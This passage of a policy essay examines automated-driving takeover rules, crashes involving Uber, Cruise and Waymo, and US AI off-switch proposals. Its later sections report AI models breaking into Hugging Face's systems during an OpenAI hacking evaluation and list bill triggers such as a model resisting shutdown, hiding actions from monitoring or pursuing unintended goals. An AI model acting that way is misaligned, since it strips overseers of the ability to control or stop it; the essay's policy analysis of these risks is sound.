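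The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. In June 2022 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the amendment described in WP.29's *UN R157* (2022), which raised the limit to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes during the minimal risk manoeuvre, so that it can reach the hard shoulder. The ten seconds stayed the same, although a car covers far more road in that time at the higher speed. If it holds a speed $v$ for ten seconds and then brakes at the limit, it travels

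$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}$$

metres before it stops.

| Speed | Distance in the ten seconds | Braking distance | Total | Time to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

If the manufacturer uses the longest intervals the regulation allows, 30 seconds may pass before the car detects that a driver who has fallen asleep is unavailable, 15 more before it issues the takeover demand, and another ten before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h the car would travel about two kilometres in those 55 seconds. This is acceptable only because the system is still driving and has to do so without the driver's help.

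Under Regulation No. 157, the car stops itself if the driver does not take over within ten seconds, whereas Boeing's 737 MAX design was safe only if pilots responded within the four seconds Boeing assumed. The car must also brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, so it should not hand control to the driver when a crash is already under way. After a severe failure, however, the system may be unable to do any of this, and the regulation then requires it only to aim at a safe handover.

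The regulation also limits the driver's power to intervene. If the car detects that a driver's input would cause an imminent collision, it may reduce or suppress that input. This would help a sleepy driver who wrenches the wheel towards a lorry, but it could also stop a driver from avoiding something the sensors missed. The only protection against that mistake is the quality of the car's own detection.

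### How long drivers need

Ten seconds is long enough for most people to take back the wheel. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured takeover times in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), with 26 drivers on a simulated motorway and no emergency. Drivers took a median of 4.6 seconds to resume control when they had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a newspaper. The slowest response, almost 26 seconds, came from a driver who had not been reading. Some participants may have been in no hurry. Eriksson and Stanton argued that designers should allow for the whole range of drivers instead of the average one.

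Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They responded more slowly when they had a device in their hands or were doing something else that needed their eyes. In line with this evidence, Regulation No. 157 requires a sound or vibration and the shutdown of built-in screens, but the shutdown does not extend to a phone in the driver's hand.

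The two results are more consistent than they appear, because most of the 129 studies gave drivers an urgent reason to act. The lower figure is also an average of averages, so it doesn't show how many drivers would miss a ten-second limit. Both figures measure when people took the controls, which is before they drive well.

Natasha Merat and colleagues measured the later point in *Transition to Manual* (2014). In a simulator, they switched the automation off either at regular intervals or when the driver had been looking away from the road. Drivers were steadier when they could predict the switch, but in both cases they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their lane position. That is three or four times the minimum in Regulation No. 157.

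The difference matters because the car stops driving itself once it detects an attentive driver holding the wheel. Someone who grabs the wheel after three seconds and looks ahead has taken over under the regulation, but may steer unsteadily for the next half-minute. The regulation requires emergency braking to stay available. It also lets manufacturers fade out the steering support gradually after the handover, but does not require this. Unsteady steering is usually harmless on an empty motorway, but it is more dangerous if the car requested the takeover because of roadworks or heavy rain.

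Eriksson and Stanton, with Victoria Banks, had 12 people use a Tesla's Autopilot on a public motorway. These drivers generally resumed control faster than those in the simulator. But Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that requires the user to keep watching, so they were not absorbed in another task.

Linda Pipkorn, Marco Dozza and Emma Tivesten studied conditions closer to real automated driving in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests* (2022). Thirty people travelled on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a hidden driver controlled it. When the car asked them to take over, they first looked down at the instrument panel. They took more than 15 seconds to look at the road as much as they did in ordinary driving. A car could reduce this delay by showing the request where the driver needs to look anyway.

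In another study by the same three researchers, *It's About Time!* (2022), drivers on a test track received a request to take over either 9 or 18 seconds before they would have hit an obstacle, which was still hidden behind the car in front. All of them had switched off the automation before the obstacle came into view, and nobody crashed. The drivers with the earlier request took just as long to put their hands on the wheel, but they began to avoid the obstacle sooner.

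Drivers did much worse in an earlier test-track experiment by Trent Victor and colleagues, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). The 76 participants used a very reliable assistance system that they had to supervise throughout. When an obstacle appeared that the system did not handle, 21 of them saw it but still hit it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. The comparison is not exact because the two experiments differed in other ways, but it suggests that drivers take over more safely when they are explicitly asked to, with several seconds' notice, than when they are expected to watch constantly.

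### Tempe: a safety operator without a warning

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and one employee sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. The NTSB published its report in November 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier movements with each change. As a result, it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay then to avoid braking for false alarms, and had left the operator to deal with any real emergency in the meantime. The first alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the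 operator took the steering wheel just before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down at a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or lessen it, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. The company seldom checked the recordings from its operator-facing cameras. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one and disabled the emergency braking fitted by the car's manufacturer, Volvo. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the crash, its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the rest.

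Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her inattention was serious, and Uber's rules prohibited phone use. But an employer that assigns one person to watch a car that almost never needs help should expect that person's attention to lapse, as the vigilance research in Bainbridge's paper had shown decades earlier. Only the operator faced a criminal penalty, which fits Elish's argument about blame unusually well.

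Regulation No. 157 would not have covered a test car on a city street. But its approach would have ruled out this arrangement, because it requires the car to brake in an emergency and does not rely on the driver to notice a hazard first.

### San Francisco: a pullover that dragged a pedestrian

An automatic stop can also cause harm. On 2 October 2023 another driver's car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

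Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had wrongly registered the crash as a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian, who was lying partly under the car. Moving out of traffic would normally be reasonable after a side impact, and the software did what its designers intended in that case. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of collision had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

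The robotaxi was in a safer state before it pulled over than after. Designers usually consider pulling over safer than stopping in a lane, because the main danger is traffic from behind, but its safety depends on detecting what is around and under the car. The manoeuvre lasted only seconds, so a remote worker could not have understood the scene and stopped it. The practical remedy was a software rule, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to make them stay where they were after certain collisions.

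California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because of a dispute over whether the company had shown officials the whole video. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, for leaving the dragging out of early crash reports. A regulator with only the collision data would see a car that detected an impact and pulled over, which looks like a successful safe stop.

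### Cars that stop and wait for help

Most automatic stops injure nobody, but they leave a stationary car that somebody has to deal with, and the rules barely specify who does this or how. In *Automated vehicles*, a preprint on privately owned cars, Kröger and Brettin (2026) compared EU, German and Swiss rules and the main technical standards. They found detailed requirements for bringing a car to a standstill but hardly any for moving it afterwards. Under the EU rules, a fully automated car may move off only after its own checks, or a person on board or at a remote centre, has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. They found no instructions for removing the car from the road if the cause remains.

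They also point out that a minimal risk manoeuvre leaves a car in the least risky condition available at the time, which is not necessarily a safe one. The car may be on a hard shoulder in fog, for example, or stopped in a lane because the hard shoulder was full. The remote operator must then decide whether leaving it there is more dangerous than moving it.

Kröger and Brettin list almost 30 reasons why a car might stop, from a failed sensor to a landslide, and the right response depends on the reason. A remote operator needs live data from inside and outside the car, a stable radio link and enough time, but a lost radio link is itself one of the reasons for stopping. The operator may be responsible for several cars and may have had nothing to do for hours. In Germany the operator mainly approves a manoeuvre that the car proposes or chooses between several. Switzerland allows only a driver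 at the scene to move a car that cannot continue by itself. Kröger and Brettin worked from scenarios and did not test operators, but the difficulties they describe are familiar from other situations where a person takes over a process that someone else was running.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many of Waymo's driverless taxis needing help at once. Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city, and a number of the taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening. It later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. By Waymo's count, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

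The time a car needs to get going again therefore includes the time it spends in a queue. Suppose that ten remote workers each need 30 seconds for a request, so that together they can answer 20 a minute. This is plenty on a normal day. If a power cut produces 60 requests a minute, the queue grows by 40 every minute. After five minutes 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait

$$\frac{200}{20} = 10 \text{ minutes}$$

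although every worker is fast and competent. An inspector who timed individual workers would miss the problem. The company has to test its remote centre against an event that affects the whole fleet.

More staff would help, but a company cannot keep a workforce on standby for a rare power cut. Reducing the number of requests the cars send to staff is a better solution. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. This removes a human check, so it is an improvement only if the cars can handle dark junctions alone. Their record on the day suggests that they can handle most of them.

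### The wider regulation of 2026

WP.29 adopted a much broader set of rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The other text is a global technical regulation, which each country has to write into its own law. A country that decides it cannot do so must give its reasons, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

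Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026. The UN formally notified the countries of it on 30 July, and they normally have six months to object, so it will probably take effect in early 2027. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, neither text covers assistance systems that a driver has to supervise. That kind of system produced the worst results in the test-track experiments.

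The fullest public account of the fallback rules is Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle security software. The rules distinguish driving features that need a "fallback user", a person who takes over on request, from those that do not. The system must check that any fallback user is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is ready or nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new term for the state after an automatic stop. An amendment of May 2026, GRVA's *ADS* (2026), set a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared for this fallback in the global text, the same figure as in Regulation No. 157.

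The readiness check could help with the early, unprepared takeover that Regulation No. 157 allows, but how much depends on what counts as ready. If a glance at the road is enough, the check will pass drivers who, based on the Swedish road study, have only begun to look.

WP.29's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) records that the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and reports from vehicles in use than on fixed tests with a pass mark. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. This approach suits software that must handle more situations than any test could include. It also gives the manufacturer more influence over which situations count, which was a weakness of Boeing's assessment of MCAS.

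Reports from vehicles in use are the check on such an argument, but the draft's reporting rules had a gap. SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out in April 2026 that manufacturers would have to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place, which the draft did not define, or a conflict with other road users on the way to the stop. Other reporting duties would presumably cover an injury like the one in San Francisco, but a car that stopped just past a blind bend without causing a crash would go unreported. A separate proposal, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), argued that features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location, so the presence of a driver should not excuse a worse stop.

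### Who is responsible during the handover

The UN rules govern the vehicle and leave the driver's legal position to each country. Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn their attention away from the road while an automated system is driving. The British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person in the driving seat of a car that is driving itself. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

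| Moment | Germany | Great Britain under the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| The system is driving | The person is still legally the driver and must stay ready to notice a demand or an obvious problem | The user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives |
| After a transition demand | The driver must take over without undue delay | The immunity lasts until the end of a set transition period |
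| The person does not respond | The driver may have breached a duty | The immunity ends with the period, even if the person has not touched the wheel |
| After the takeover | Ordinary driver's duties | Ordinary driver's duties |

German law requires the system to demand a takeover with "sufficient" time in reserve but does not say how much. A court would have to decide whether a driver who took eight seconds to put down a newspaper had delayed unduly, and the experiments suggest that eight seconds is quite ordinary. The duty to react to obvious problems without any demand is harder on drivers, because the law allows them to look away, yet they can be at fault for missing something that would have been obvious to a person who was looking. Lawyers usually resolve this by limiting the duty to signs that even a distracted person would notice, such as violent shaking or a siren.

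The British rule is clearer, since a user-in-charge knows that responsibility for the driving passes at a definite point. The car also has to keep driving safely during the transition period and deal safely with a user who fails to respond. But a driver who responds promptly loses the immunity on taking control, perhaps with most of the transition period unused, and might need another half a minute to steer steadily. Courts judge careless driving by what a competent and careful driver would have done in the circumstances, so they can consider that the driver had only just taken over. The Act could have removed the doubt by protecting drivers for a short period after a handover, at least against prosecution for the unsteadiness that researchers find in nearly everybody.

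Compensation for the injured depends much less on timing, because victims do not have to prove what happened in the ten seconds after a takeover demand. In Germany the registered keeper of a car is liable for the harm it causes whether or not anyone was at fault, and the 2017 reform doubled the maximum amounts for automated driving. In Great Britain a 2018 Act requires the insurer to pay when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

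The driver may have to prove what happened during a takeover, and the best evidence comes from the car. German law requires automated cars to record when control passes between the system and the driver and when the system requests a takeover. Regulation No. 157 also requires a recorder for these events. The record can show, for example, that the driver took the wheel 3.2 seconds after the request, but not whether the driver understood the reason for it by then.

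## Off-switch rules and bills in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to the stop clause in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Montana nearly adopted an off-switch duty for critical infrastructure in 2025, and since July 2026 members of Congress have proposed duties for the largest AI models. American proposals for an AI off switch mostly leave the decision to an executive or a federal official, who is much further from the system than a driver taking over from an automated car. The model they stop may be running inside thousands of other organisations' services.

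### Montana's lost off switch

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) began as a bill with an off-switch duty for critical infrastructure facilities that an AI system controlled wholly or partly. Deployers had to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". They had to consider what a full shutdown might disrupt. They also had to test a plan for keeping the facility running without the AI and review that plan every year.

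This duty would have handled takeovers better than Article 14 does, because it covered the plant as well as the software and a test of the plan would have given the operators some practice. "Reasonable" is a loose time limit, but an inspector could have judged it against the plant's time margin.

The text that the Montana Legislature enacted has none of this. The deployer only has to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy after deploying the system, and consider a recognised framework such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency. A plan prepared under federal requirements is also enough. Nobody has to test the policy, and it need not include a way to switch the AI off. The same wording is now in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). The Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) records that the governor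 signed the bill on 16 April 2025, and still describes it as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

The enacted duty is also narrower in scope. *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), by the bill-tracking company MultiState, reports that state law lists 22 categories of critical facility, including power plants, water systems and major factories. But the duty applies only to a "critical" AI system, one that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision". The Act does not define that phrase, which other states' bills have used for decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so a program that sets pump speeds might not qualify.

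The Act mainly protects a right to own and use computing resources, so state and local restrictions must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The introduced bill's example of such an interest was ensuring that people could shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control. Another edit replaced that example with ensuring that the facility has a risk management policy. The list of interests is not exhaustive, and a later legislature could change it, but officials who wanted an off-switch rule would now have to defend it without the shutdown example.

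### Federal guidance for plants

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published principles for using AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment such as valves and circuit breakers. Australia's cybersecurity centre and agencies from several other countries joined it. The guidance advises operators of critical infrastructure to keep people responsible for safety decisions, ensure that a failing AI component does not cause the whole process to fail, and keep the ability to run the plant without the AI. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

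The guidance covers both operator competence and the state in which the AI leaves the system. Google's cooling controller takes a similar approach, handing control back to fixed rules. The guidance is voluntary, however, and gives no method for working out whether operators have enough time to take over. A Montana utility could comply with state law after considering a different framework and never plan for operating without its AI.

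### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) is a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its two sponsors, the Californian Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texan Republican Nathaniel Moran, put it forward on 23 July 2026, a week after the AI company Hugging Face disclosed a break-in that OpenAI's models had carried out during a test. The bill covers companies that offer AI models but not the plants and offices that use them.

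The sponsors' draft of 13 July covers a model if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. A company is covered if it offers such a model to others through a hosted service or a programming interface and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting its affiliates' revenue. The draft exempts companies that provide a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA, would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, so coverage could change considerably without another vote in Congress.

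A company that builds a product on somebody else's model could also qualify if it earned enough, though it could switch off only its own product. A developer that only publishes a model for others to download seems to fall outside the definition, and no central switch could stop the downloaded copies.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. They would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. When writing the rules, DHS would also have to consider requiring graduated measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk.

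| Measure | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Throttling the model's speed, its users' access or its computing power | A slower service that may form queues |
| Disabling or restricting one capability | Other uses continue, but tasks that need the capability fail |
| Suspending or shutting down the model | Every service that relied on it needs a substitute |
| Moving a dependent operation to a backup or an earlier version | A working service, if the substitute is ready and does not share the fault |

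The last measure in the draft comes closest to protecting dependent services. DHS must consider it, along with the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but could decide to require nothing. The draft does not require any company to keep an earlier model ready or any customer to be able to use one.

### Orders from Homeland Security

Under a bill from Reps. Lieu and Moran, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes this as a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The draft is narrower, because a covered incident must already have occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. The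 other kinds require no harm, so an order could still come well before a disaster. They include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealing its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The action ordered would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its activity records, and tell operators and users how the order affects them, as far as practicable. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and if the Secretary did not answer, the request would be treated as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

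A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The larger fine would be about 14 times the daily revenue of a company at the revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its model. A company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it might find paying the fine cheaper than shutting down. The Attorney General's power to seek a court order would probably matter more against a company of that size.

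### An incident inside a test

The draft might not cover the incident that drew attention to it, because it counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is adversarial testing in a controlled environment. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the break-in happened "during an internal evaluation" of its models' hacking abilities, and reports that one of the models had not been released.

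OpenAI could argue that everything its models did was part of a test. The better answer is that a model inside another company's computers has left the controlled environment. But the draft requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming, and it does not define "other structured testing". A lawyer could also dispute whether the models' goal was unintended, since OpenAI had prompted them to attack computer systems, although not that company's.

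It is also unclear whether the draft would cover the unreleased model. If DHS applied the revenue and availability conditions to each model separately, the draft could never cover one that a company had not yet sold. If DHS applied them to a company's large models as a group, the draft would cover the unreleased ones along with the released ones. Congress could remove both doubts by expressly covering unreleased models and ending the testing exemption as soon as a test affects an outsider's systems. The mismatch may be due to timing, because the sponsors' draft predates Hugging Face's announcement by three days.

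### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler rule. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

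Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into their analysis of drug prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes Paul calling it "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor. Kennedy said his party had no interest in the subject.

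The cost and revenue thresholds in the House bill would meet much of Paul's objection about scope, but not his objection about procedure. Other members of Congress have proposed different controls. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Sanders' office describes a new agency that would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have NIST write standards for identifying AI agents, monitoring them in real time and letting people revoke their access. Revoking one agent's access is much narrower than shutting down a model, because service continues for everyone else.

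### Deciding from a distance

Whoever orders a shutdown may not have all the relevant information. An official in Washington is unlikely to know how a particular model behaves or what depends on it. CISA has technical staff, but the company holds most of the data. The company's engineers know the model better but may know little about their customers' plants and hospitals.

The two bills differ more clearly in how quickly a model could be stopped. The government may first hear of an incident from the company's report, which can arrive 15 days after the company learns of it. If officials then take two days to decide, any harm that develops within those 17 days will happen before the order, whereas the company's own engineers might have stopped the model within an hour. A federal order is a poor defence against a fast incident. It is more useful when a company knows about a danger and refuses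 to act, a case Kennedy's bill does not address because it trusts the company to press the button.

For fast incidents, safety depends on the company's staff recognising the problem and being allowed to stop a product that earns millions of dollars a day. The House draft requires a technical capability but no drills, and it specifies an audit only after an order. DHS could partly address this by writing rules that require companies to rehearse an unannounced shutdown and report how long it took, much as the NRC has nuclear plants time their crews.

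### Services that relied on the model

A narrow order can lead a company to cut off all users if it lacks the controls to carry the order out. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models after a report that researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", Roll Call reports, and suspended access for everybody. The department lifted the controls later that month. The episode supports the House draft's requirement that companies be able to suspend particular accounts and patterns of use, although a company would still need to know which accounts an order covered.

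Stopping a model can also interrupt work halfway. If an AI agent is stopped after moving half of a company's records from one database to another, both databases are left incomplete. Like the crew of flight 302, the staff take over in whatever condition the automation has left, and they have to work out where the agent stopped.

Longer stops create a different problem. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the question of continuity for businesses that use these models. Imagine a hospital group whose AI model reads 6,000 patient messages a day and passes the urgent ones to staff. Without it, the staff can read 2,000 a day. If a shutdown order lasts the seven days that a request for reconsideration can take, the unread messages will number

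$$7 \times (6{,}000 - 2{,}000) = 28{,}000$$

and some of them will be urgent. The hospital could prepare a second supplier or a simple set of sorting rules, but it would have to do so before the order came. If thousands of customers turned to the same rival model on the same morning, the rival might not have enough computing power for all of them.

The federal bill would require suppliers to be able to stop a model. Text dropped from Montana's bill after its introduction would have helped by requiring facilities to be able to keep running without the model. A shutdown is much safer when both requirements are met. Officials could also order one with less hesitation if they knew that hospitals and utilities had tested their fallbacks.

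### The arguments for and against

Supporters say the law lets each company decide whether to maintain the ability to stop its models. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions or escapes human control. Lieu argues that the need is growing because AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation called his bill a "commonsense safeguard". Supporters can also point out that a shutdown capability is cheap for a company that controls its servers, and that companies should build it before they need it.

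Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the discussion starts from a technical misunderstanding. He told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. Monitoring complements a stop function because people need a warning to know when to use it. FindLaw asks how anyone would know to act if systems became very good at concealing their capabilities, a problem for monitoring as much as for the switch.

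Other critics worry about who would hold the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says "the catch" is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would decide, what the switch would shut off and when using it would be justified. The House draft answers these questions in part by listing incidents, requiring consultation and providing a route to a court. But its phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe a serious escape or a trivial software error, and an order takes effect before any judge sees it. Supporters would reply that a shutdown that had to wait for a judge would come too late.

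### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Neither federal bill had become law by the start of December. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) reported the day before Kennedy's attempt that senators expected no movement on Kennedy's bill, Sanders's ban or a safety bill from Josh Hawley. According to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, ten more House members, one of them a Republican, had joined Moran as cosponsors of H.R. 9917 by 5 October. The tracker listed no recorded votes.

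No state appears to have enacted a general off-switch duty either. California's legislature passed one in 2024 for developers of the most expensive models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California's 2025 law on advanced AI and New York's RAISE Act rely on safety plans and incident reports instead. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), states may now move faster than Congress because Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the November elections.

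Democrats also won both houses of Congress. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and President Trump said before the elections that he would veto Democratic legislation. Moran is one of three co-chairs of a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety, whose members plan to help write AI bills and assess the causes of AI malfunctions.
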